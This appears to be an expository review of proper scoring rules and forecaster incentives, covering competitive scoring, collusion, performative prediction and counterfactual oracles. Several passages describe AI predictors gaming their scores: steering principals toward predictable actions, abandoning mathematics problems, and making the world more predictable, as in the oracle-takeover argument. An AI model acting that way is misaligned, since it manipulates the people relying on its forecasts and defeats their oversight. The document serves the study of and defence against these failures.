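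Averaging can fail with three forecasters. Suppose treatment A works 90% of the time and treatment B works 60% of the time, but all three forecasters say that A never works and B works 60% of the time. If one of them switches to 100% for A and 0% for B, the averages become 33% and 40%, so the principal still chooses B. No forecaster can gain by changing their report alone. Two of them could gain by correcting the error together, and the third would lose. Hudson proves that averaging works for any number of forecasters who can cooperate in this way. The principal can also fix the problem by occasionally leaving a random forecaster out of the average, or by picking one forecaster at random and following their forecasts.

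These methods don't guarantee accurate forecasts for actions the principal doesn't take, but a rival can sometimes punish a large lie. Suppose two actions have a 50% and a 25% chance of success, and one forecaster says the second has no chance. The rival can get the second action tested by claiming slightly more than 50% for it. Under the Brier score, both forecasts are wrong by about 25 percentage points, so the rival gains nothing. Under the log score, the rival gains whenever the first forecaster gives the second action less than about an 8% chance.

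To make honesty strictly best for every action, the principal can choose an action that the forecasters disagree about whenever there is one. But then a tiny error in one forecast could lead the principal to take a terrible action. It is safer to choose at random among the actions the principal finds acceptable. Under mild conditions on how the principal randomizes, this makes honesty strictly best for all of those actions. Chen and colleagues' method for a single forecaster requires some chance of every action, so a hospital using it might have to give a treatment that it believes is fatal. Choosing only among acceptable actions avoids this.

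The principal must also describe the actions in enough detail. If someone choosing lunch asks only about restaurants, a forecaster can still influence which dish they order. More detail means more options, but the principal can repeatedly split the options in half and ask what will happen if the final choice comes from each half. This finds the best of 1,024 options in ten comparisons. Hudson also describes a shortcut in which a forecaster predicts the final choice and the principal then compares it with all the other options in one step.

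### Why the payments have to cancel

Hudson proves that these competitive rules are the only symmetric rules that can give forecasters the right incentives whatever the principal prefers. The principal may also pay each forecaster an amount that depends only on the others' reports, since the forecaster can't change it. The reason for the result is roughly that a symmetric rule contains no information about which outcomes the principal wants. If honest forecasters earned more from one action than another, some principal would prefer the action that paid them less.

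Witkowski and colleagues describe a similar result that Lambert and others proved in 2008 for betting pools in which everyone stakes the same amount. If such a pool pays out exactly what it takes in, treats participants alike and strictly rewards honesty, it must use a proper score in a particular form, under some technical conditions. Lambert's result assumes that the payments balance, while Hudson derives that balance from the need for honest advice.

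Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident in AI systems. That follows for symmetric scoring rules, but a developer who can express the principal's goals in the score has other options, such as rewarding the forecaster according to the principal's results.

### Training forecasters to compete

Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in a simulated decision with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. Eight other numbers described the circumstances, and a randomly generated network determined the true probabilities. The simulated principal had random preferences and was more likely to take actions with better-looking forecasts. Hudson deliberately encouraged steering by including both each forecast's accuracy and its effect on the principal's choice in the training signal.

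Without competition, the models became very accurate about the actions the principal took, because they steered the principal towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's utility stopped improving at about the same time. The problem was self-reinforcing, because when a model forecast an action poorly, training pushed it to steer the principal away from that action and discouraged corrections that would have made the principal more likely to take it.

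Hudson tried two forms of competition. In one, each model competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In the other, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network to get two slightly different forecasts from the same model. With either method, accuracy across all actions and the principal's utility kept improving.

A second experiment began with models that had already learned to steer. Competing against an identical copy reduced steering about as well as removing the principal's choice from the training signal. The two methods are almost the same mathematically, because identical forecasts always get identical scores, so a model can't gain by changing the action. Competition between slightly different forecasts reduced steering faster and further than removing the choice from the signal, and produced higher utility. Its advantage over competition between identical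 copies was not statistically significant. Hudson suggests that small differences help because the model with the more accurate forecast gains if the principal takes the action that forecast describes.

These results show that competition can counteract a strong incentive to steer, but they come from a small simulation where the developer could have removed the incentive directly. Competition would be more useful where the developer can't. The main experiments gave every action some chance of being chosen, so they don't test the theorem about a principal who always takes the best action. In one check, Hudson let the principal choose only among actions with above-median expected utility, and the results barely changed.

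### Rivals who know less

Hudson's proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Without this assumption, a forecaster can again have an incentive to steer the outcome. A forecaster's expected payment includes the rival's penalty, D(q, r₂), which depends on the event as well as on the rival's report. If the rival knows nothing and always reports 50%, an accurate forecaster's expected payment under the Brier score is (q − 0.5)². This is exactly 0.25 more than the ordinary Brier score for every q, so the reward for certainty is as large as under the ordinary score.

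In the intensive care example, an honest forecaster with such a rival earns 0.09, because the hospital gives extra care. The forecaster could instead say that 95% of patients die with extra care and 90% die without it. The rival's 50% would then be the more favourable forecast for both options, so the options would look equal. If the hospital then withholds the extra care to save money, the forecaster earns 0.16.

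More generally, the better-informed forecaster gains by steering the principal towards whatever the rival understands least. A forecaster who can also influence the event can create this advantage by secretly arranging an outcome the rival doesn't expect, just as they could if they were scored against a fixed benchmark.

Hudson considers the problem less worrying when the forecasters are two copies of one AI model, because they would have the same information. But the proof treats the rival's report as fixed, whereas identical copies with the same input make the same report and score zero whatever it is. A copy that took this into account would have no reason to prefer an honest report. The training method in Hudson's experiments avoided this by holding the rival forecast constant while adjusting the model.

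### Forecasters who cooperate

Two competing forecasters can't raise their total payment by colluding, because their payments always sum to zero. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) points out that this protection doesn't extend to larger groups. Even two forecasters can still agree on the same false forecasts, without either losing points, if both want a particular decision for reasons other than payment.

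With three forecasters, two can profit at the third's expense. Suppose one believes that rain is 40% likely and another believes 80%. If both report 60% instead, their combined Brier score rises by 0.08 whether or not it rains. Under the competitive rule, the pair keeps half of this gain, 0.04, and the third forecaster receives 0.04 less. Chun and Shachter prove that, for yes-or-no events, any group of two or more forecasters who disagree can make a sure profit this way, as long as at least one forecaster is outside the group.

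The forecasters don't even have to know they are colluding. Chun and Shachter describe a web portal that collects people's forecasts, submits the same compromise forecast for everyone, and pays each person what their own forecast would have earned. The portal makes a guaranteed profit without knowing anything about the event, and the principal never learns that people disagreed.

Neyman and Roughgarden found a rule that makes such sure profits impossible for any number of forecasters, but it doesn't cancel the reward for certainty. With three forecasters, each receives the quadratic score of their own report, minus four times the score of the others' average report, plus a weight times the probability that this average gave to what happened. If all three are accurate, each one's expected payment is (weight − 3) times the best attainable expected quadratic score, so a weight of 3 would cancel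 the reward for certainty. But for yes-or-no events, the proof that collusion can't be profitable requires a weight that is either negative or at least 16. The forecasters gain from less certain events if the weight is negative and from more certain ones if it is at least 16. A principal worried about both collusion and the reward for certainty does better with two forecasters.

### A simpler division of work

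A principal with two experts could avoid competition between them by dividing the work as described earlier. One expert recommends an action and receives a share of the result, and the other forecasts the action's outcome and receives a score for the forecast. This works even if the experts have different information, because neither one's payment depends on how well the other does.

Hudson's objection that people find it hard to specify their utility is weaker here, because the principal only has to rate the outcome that happens. Under competition, the principal has to compare whole probability distributions instead of rating an outcome, and this may be harder if the outcomes are complicated.

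The stronger argument for competition is that the principal sees the forecasts before deciding. Competition also works for a principal who doesn't want to maximize average utility, such as one who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome. But dividing the work is safer if the experts know different things.

### Estimating the inaccuracy penalty

Boeken and colleagues remove G without a second forecaster. A principal who knew the true probability could apply the inaccuracy penalty directly, but wouldn't need a forecast. Boeken and colleagues show that an estimate is enough if it is correct on average.

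Suppose the forecaster reports r, and the event then happens in a share s of n independent cases with the same true probability. For the Brier score, the estimated penalty is

(s − r)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

If the forecaster says 70% and the event happens in six of ten cases, the estimated penalty is 0.01 − 0.24/9, or about −0.017. A negative penalty means the forecaster receives points. The real inaccuracy penalty can't be negative, but the estimate sometimes has to be in order to average zero for an accurate forecaster.

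The second term corrects for luck. Even if the true probability is 70%, the event won't always happen in exactly seven of ten cases, so the squared gap (s − r)² is too large on average. The excess is q(1 − q)/n, the variance of a single outcome divided by the number of cases. Without the correction, the forecaster would still have an incentive to make the event more certain, though with ten cases that incentive would be only a tenth as strong as under the Brier score.

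Two cases are enough for the method to work on average. After a forecast of 70%, the penalty is 0.09 if the event happens both times, −0.21 if it happens once and 0.49 if it never happens. If the true probability is 70%, the average penalty is exactly zero. But the penalty is very noisy. Its standard deviation is 0.21, while a forecast that is ten percentage points off raises the average by only 0.01. In simulations with between 2 and 46 cases, Boeken and colleagues found that the corrected estimate was right on average at every sample size. The uncorrected estimate was biased, but less so with more cases.

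They also give a version for quantities such as temperature, based on the energy score, which is related to CRPS. Its correction uses the average distance between pairs of observed outcomes. Someone forecasting an office's temperature would no longer gain by holding the thermostat steady, because the correction would shrink along with the spread of temperatures.

For conditional forecasts, the principal needs at least two outcomes for each action taken. In the earlier example of two suppliers, the false forecast that makes the company switch would incur an average penalty of 0.0225, compared with zero for an honest forecast. But the forecaster can still lie about an action the company doesn't take without changing the forecaster's payment. To make honesty strictly best for every action, the company must give each one some chance of being chosen.

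### Indifference between good and bad outcomes

Without G, the forecaster has no reason to prefer one self-consistent forecast to another. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate once depositors have reacted. The table shows the expected payments if the newspaper could observe many banks in the same position.

| Published chance of a run | True chance after publication | Expected Brier score | Expected payment without G |
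|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | −0.09 | 0 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.24 | 0 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.09 | 0 |
| 100% | 94.6% | −0.054 | −0.003 |

The forecaster no longer gains by exaggerating, but has no reason to choose the forecast that probably saves the bank over the one that probably ruins it.

Competition can produce the same payments with a single bank. The newspaper would publish one forecaster's number, show it to a rival, and keep the rival's forecast secret until the result was known. The rival would do best by reporting the true chance, including any effect of the published number, so the first forecaster would lose exactly the inaccuracy penalty.

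### What the principal has to supply

Competition needs only one outcome but requires a second forecaster about as well informed as the first. When the forecasts guide a decision, the principal must also be able to rank them and follow a suitable rule when they disagree. Hudson's theorems about decisions assume that forecasts affect the outcome only through the principal's action. Estimation needs only one forecaster and works even if the forecast affects the outcome in other ways, as long as an accurate forecast exists. But the principal must observe several outcomes under the same forecast and conditions. A hospital with many similar patients might manage this, but someone asking about next year's election could not.

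The two methods also differ in how they reward research. Suppose someone draws a coin at random before each toss from the box with two bent coins, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Heads will come up half the time, so a forecaster who always says 50% without looking will have an estimated penalty that averages zero, the same as a forecaster who examines every coin. Estimation rewards examining the coin only if the principal can toss the same coin repeatedly. Under competition, examining the coin raises a forecaster's expected payment by 0.16 whether or not the rival has looked. But if both forecasters examine it, each still expects a payment of zero, so the principal would have to add a fee to cover their costs.

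A principal with one forecaster and one unrepeatable event can't use either method. For a yes-or-no event, exponential scoring rules can still reduce the error in a published forecast, but they don't remove the forecaster's interest in the outcome.

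## When a trained predictor would learn to influence outcomes

The models that stopped attempting mathematics problems had learned to act on an incentive in their score. A model that forecasts elections or prices may have a similar incentive, but whether it learns to act on that incentive depends on how developers train it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the score, revealed if the training method would teach that behaviour given enough time and a capable enough model, and pursued if the model behaves that way.

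### Learning from questions that have already resolved

Suppose developers train a model on questions from 2024, such as whether a bill became law that year. The model's forecasts can't change the answers, so the best attainable score, G, is the same for every report. Any training method can therefore raise the score only by reducing the inaccuracy penalty, D. Treutlein and Hudson conclude in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that a model trained on historical data may learn a great deal about the world without learning to influence it, because influencing it gives no advantage in training.

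When a predictor is trained on live questions, however, people may read its forecasts and react before the outcome is known. Developers can improve these forecasts in two ways, with different results.

### Refitting and searching

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions change the data they are later judged on. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper defines two standards for such models, which can also be applied to a report of a single probability. Let f(r) be the true probability that results from reporting r. A report r is performatively stable if no other report would score better with the true probability held at f(r). It is performatively optimal if no other report would score better when the true probability changes with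 the report. Under a strictly proper rule, the stable reports are exactly the self-consistent ones, where f(r) = r.

Take the influence function from the earlier example,

f(r) = 0.7 + 0.2(r − 0.7).

A forecaster who starts by publishing 90% finds that the event happens 74% of the time. If the forecaster then publishes 74%, it happens 70.8% of the time, and publishing 70.8% brings it to about 70.2%. Each refit removes four fifths of the remaining distance to the honest forecast of 70%, so the forecasts settle there. A forecaster who instead tries different reports on many similar events and keeps the one with the best average Brier score will settle at 76.7%.

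The difference arises because the expected score's derivative has two parts, one for accuracy and one for influence. Ordinary gradient training calculates how a slightly different report would have changed the score, given the same outcome. On average, this gives only the accuracy part, which is zero at 70%, so training stops there. The influence part is 0.08 at that point, so a search that counts both parts continues upwards until they cancel at 76.7%. Machine-learning researchers say that ordinary training has a "stop-gradient" on the outcome.

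Perdomo and colleagues give a slightly more general version of this example, in which the chance of heads is 50%, plus a fixed tilt μ, plus ε times the forecast's distance from 50%. The stable forecast is 50% + μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one is 50% + μ/(1 − 2ε). When μ is 0.16 and ε is 0.2, these are the 70% and 76.7% given earlier.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting settles if the penalty for error is smooth and curves strongly enough, and if small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. Without these conditions, it may never settle. In the Covid-19 example, where officials impose distancing whenever the forecast is above 50%, refitting would alternate between forecasts of 0% and 100% forever.

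Refitting also doesn't necessarily lead to a good outcome. In the bank-run example, it can settle on a forecast of 90%. Treutlein and Hudson still prefer it to searching, because the forecasts are honest and the process doesn't select the outcome that scores best. They consider it safest to ask only about things that the forecast can't influence.

### Regret and small traders

Oesterheld and colleagues show that two other arrangements also favour self-consistent forecasts. One is no-regret learning, which compares a forecaster's score with what a better forecaster would have scored on the same events. In the linear example, if a forecaster always publishes 76.7%, the event happens 71.3% of the time. Forecasting 71.3% for those same events would have scored 0.0028 better on average, and this difference is the regret. The honest forecast of 70% has no regret. Under some technical conditions,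 a forecaster's average regret shrinks to zero if and only if the average error does.

The result depends on comparing forecasts on the same events. Other researchers define regret by what would have happened if the forecaster had published something else. By that definition, a forecaster has no regret after publishing 76.7% but does after publishing the honest 70%.

The other arrangement is a market with many small traders, each scored by a proper rule, where the published forecast is the average of their forecasts weighted by capital. A trader with 1% of the capital has only 1% of the influence, so the limit on that trader's error is also 1% as large. In the linear example, that limit is a tenth of a percentage point under the Brier score. One large trader can make the published forecast less accurate. If a single trader has half the capital and many small ones share the rest, the large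 trader does best by reporting 72.5%. The small traders correctly report 70.3%, so the published forecast is 71.4%.

### How influence could still be learned

Hudson lists four ways a predictor might come to influence outcomes even though its developers didn't intend to train it to. The model may search over possible forecasts, models may be selected by their scores, behavior learned on past data may carry over to live use, or training may use a method that doesn't rely on gradients.

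A model that searches would consider several reports, estimate the consequences of each, and publish the one with the highest expected score. Developers might build this search in, or it might emerge in training. Some researchers look for the performatively optimal model, which has the lowest error once its own effects on outcomes are counted. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) develops methods for finding it efficiently, because performatively stable models can do far worse by that measure. This aim is sensible if the developer wants only low error, but not if the developer wants forecasts that don't influence the outcome.

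Training can reward a forecaster for influencing the outcome whether or not it uses gradients, provided the training signal includes the change in the outcome that the forecast caused. Reinforcement learning commonly uses policy gradients, which try out forecasts at random and make the higher-scoring ones more likely. As Oesterheld and colleagues point out, this rewards a forecast for its effects as well as its accuracy, so with live outcomes it would lead to 76.7% rather than 70%. The same is true of a system that learns to estimate the score of each possible report and then picks the report with the highest estimate. The training signal would include much less of the change caused by the forecast if training compared several forecasts of the same question with one another, because a single outcome would determine all their scores.

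Developers could select for influence by keeping the best-scoring model, and customers could do so by choosing the forecasting company with the best record. This selection is stronger when forecasts have a larger effect on events. Suppose one company publishes the honest 70%, another publishes 76.7%, and each forecasts its own set of events like those in the linear example. The second company's average score is better by only 0.0027, a difference that luck would usually hide. A customer would need about 50,000 resolved questions from each company before the expected difference was twice its standard error. If each percentage point of the forecast moved the event's probability by 0.6 percentage points instead of 0.2, a company that always said 100% would lead by an average of 0.09, and about 70 questions from each company would be enough.

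### What selection did in simulations

Krueger and colleagues tested selection on two very simple problems. In one, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. So the learner can accept an extra squared error of just over 0.25 now to make a later prediction easier.

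Under ordinary gradient training, learners almost never learned to sacrifice accuracy to make the next round more predictable. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, and randomly adjusts their learning settings. With this addition, learners in large populations often made that sacrifice, even though the scoring formula had not changed.

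The other problem was a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the learner half a point immediately and gains it a full point in the next round. The learner was set up to value only the current round, so it should never have cooperated. Under population-based training it often did, even when selection happened after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a round earlier, so it is already receiving the benefit when selection happens. The same correlation also led Q-learning, a standard method with no selection, to keep cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

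In another simulation, a news site's recommender predicts what users will click. Showing users a topic increases their interest in it, and users who dislike what they see visit less often. Recommenders trained with population-based training became accurate sooner than those trained without it, but they also changed users' interests more and narrowed the audience faster. These larger effects appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. Less accurate ones caused less change than those trained without population-based training.

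Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that a different learner benefits from each sacrifice, nearly eliminated the behaviour in the two simple problems but didn't work well for the news site.

These results show that changing the training method can reveal a previously hidden incentive without changing the score. They provide little evidence of how often this would happen in practice, because every environment included an easy means of influence. Hudson's later simulations don't settle this either, because the incentive to steer was built into them.

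### From past questions to live ones

A model trained only on resolved questions may later make forecasts that people read. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) points out that its training doesn't specify what it should do then. The model's forecasts had no chance to change the outcomes in training, so it had no reason to learn either to take such effects into account or to ignore them.

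A model that has learned to report what it expects would give the same answers throughout training as a model that has learned to pick the highest-scoring report. Their answers would differ only once people started to react to the predictions. Language models also learn from text in which people reason about the effects of their own predictions, so a model would already have been exposed to the idea that a prediction can influence the outcome.

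There is some reason to expect a model to learn the simpler habit of forecasting without comparing the consequences of different reports. That comparison takes extra computation and never improves the score on past questions, so training on those questions does not reward it. But a model may have learned to plan in some other way, such as through training to carry out tasks, and it might apply the same skill to its forecasts.

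### The argument about powerful predictors

Some researchers have proposed building oracles, very capable AI systems that only answer questions, as a safer alternative to systems that pursue goals. Hubinger and colleagues argue that an oracle could be dangerous even if it cared only about the accuracy of its next forecast. If its forecasts affect what people do, it scores best when the resulting outcome is almost certain. They note that living humans are harder to predict than dead ones, and see no reason to expect highly predictable worlds to be good.

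Hubinger and colleagues argue that even if people wouldn't act on a forecast of disaster in a way that brought it about, this would only restrict the oracle to futures that look good to the forecast's readers, who may be poor judges of complicated events far ahead. People may also help cause an outcome they can see is bad. If an oracle predicts that share prices will fall, each investor does better by selling, and the sales make prices fall.

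The argument depends on several conditions, any of which could fail. The system has to choose its reports by their expected score, taking into account how the reports affect the outcome. Hubinger and colleagues think it is plausible that predictive models would do this, and dangerous if they did, but they don't claim that models generally will. The system also has to know how people will respond to its reports, and the response has to be strong. Finally, its forecasts have to cover a lot of the world, because the score rewards predictability only in the outcomes it measures. A forecaster scored on tomorrow's rain gains nothing from a population that is easier to predict, unless that also makes the rain easier to predict.

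The last point offers less protection against a system that writes long, detailed descriptions of the future, or one that optimizes for its scores on later questions. Such a system could also gain by influencing which questions people ask it. The argument is a good reason not to assume that a predictor is harmless because it only predicts, but it doesn't establish that ordinary training would produce a dangerous one.

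### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle" to remove the incentive to influence outcomes. Before anyone sees a forecast, a random draw determines whether it is hidden. In the rare cases when it is, an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the forecast with a proper rule. In all other cases, people read the forecast and the oracle gets a reward of zero, whatever happens. The oracle earns points only when nobody has read its forecast, so it does best by reporting what would happen if nobody read it.

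In the Covid-19 example, the officials would do nothing without a forecast and cases would rise, so a counterfactual oracle would report a 100% chance of many cases. The officials would read this and impose distancing, and cases would stay low. The forecast would be wrong about what happened but useful as a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about forecasts of risks, which people usually want to prove false. It also describes a variant in which the hidden forecasts occur only in the world model that the system uses for planning.

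Armstrong and O'Rourke tested their design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned to predict almost perfectly what profits would be if nobody read its predictions, but those predictions were wrong when people did read them. For a company that would have earned 6, it predicted 6 and the company earned 7.8. A self-consistent prediction, one that would still be correct after people read it, would have been 10.5. Someone deciding whether to invest would want that prediction, while 6 would be more useful to someone who wanted to know how the company was doing on its own.

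The method also has practical limits:

- The system learns only from hidden forecasts. If the draw hides one in a hundred, it takes 10,000 forecasts to get 100 scores.
- The principal has to manage without the forecast whenever the draw hides it, and can't ask a second oracle the same question. Otherwise the first oracle would predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer.
- The automatic system must be able to find out the answer. Asking whether a treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment even when the forecast is hidden.

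Hubinger and colleagues describe a further difficulty with many predictors. Even if nobody reads one system's forecast, other systems may predict its contents, and people may act on those predictions. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the system would have to predict a world with no powerful AI, which makes its forecasts less relevant to the real one.

### Language models trained to forecast

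Training on resolved questions resembles the counterfactual design, because nobody read the model's forecast before the event. Several groups have trained language models this way. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) used 9,800 Polymarket questions that resolved between July and mid-December 2024. The model produced forecasts, and the researchers ranked them by how close they were to the known outcomes to create the training data.

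*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model directly on the Brier score. One version gave a score of −0.25 whenever the model failed to state a usable probability. A forecast of 50% earns the same score, so the model could not raise its expected score by refusing to answer.

Newer forecasters can search for evidence. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a model to search for information before forecasting, again with a Brier reward. The researchers blocked prediction-market sites, removed material published after each question's cutoff date, and had a second model check what remained for hints about the outcome. The filters were meant to stop the model from finding the answer. An agent that can only read old pages about a settled question also can't change the outcome, so it can only improve its score by forecasting better.

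Live training removes part of that protection, because the outcome isn't yet settled when the agent makes its forecast, so the agent could in principle affect it. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026), for example, presents a reinforcement learning environment that rewards predictive agents according to real-world outcomes as they occur. In practice, an agent that can only read, and whose forecasts nobody acts on, has almost no influence to learn from. The risk would be greater if developers combined live rewards with a large readership, or with tools that let the agent post messages, trade or send instructions.

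Nobody appears to have shown a trained forecaster changing an event in the outside world to improve its score. The lack of examples is weak evidence that it wouldn't happen, since most of this training made it impossible and none of these projects set out to look for it. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model forecasting agents, lists feedback between published forecasts and outcomes among the problems that future work needs to address. Developers could begin by withholding a random half of their live forecasts and checking whether events turn out differently when people have read the forecasts.
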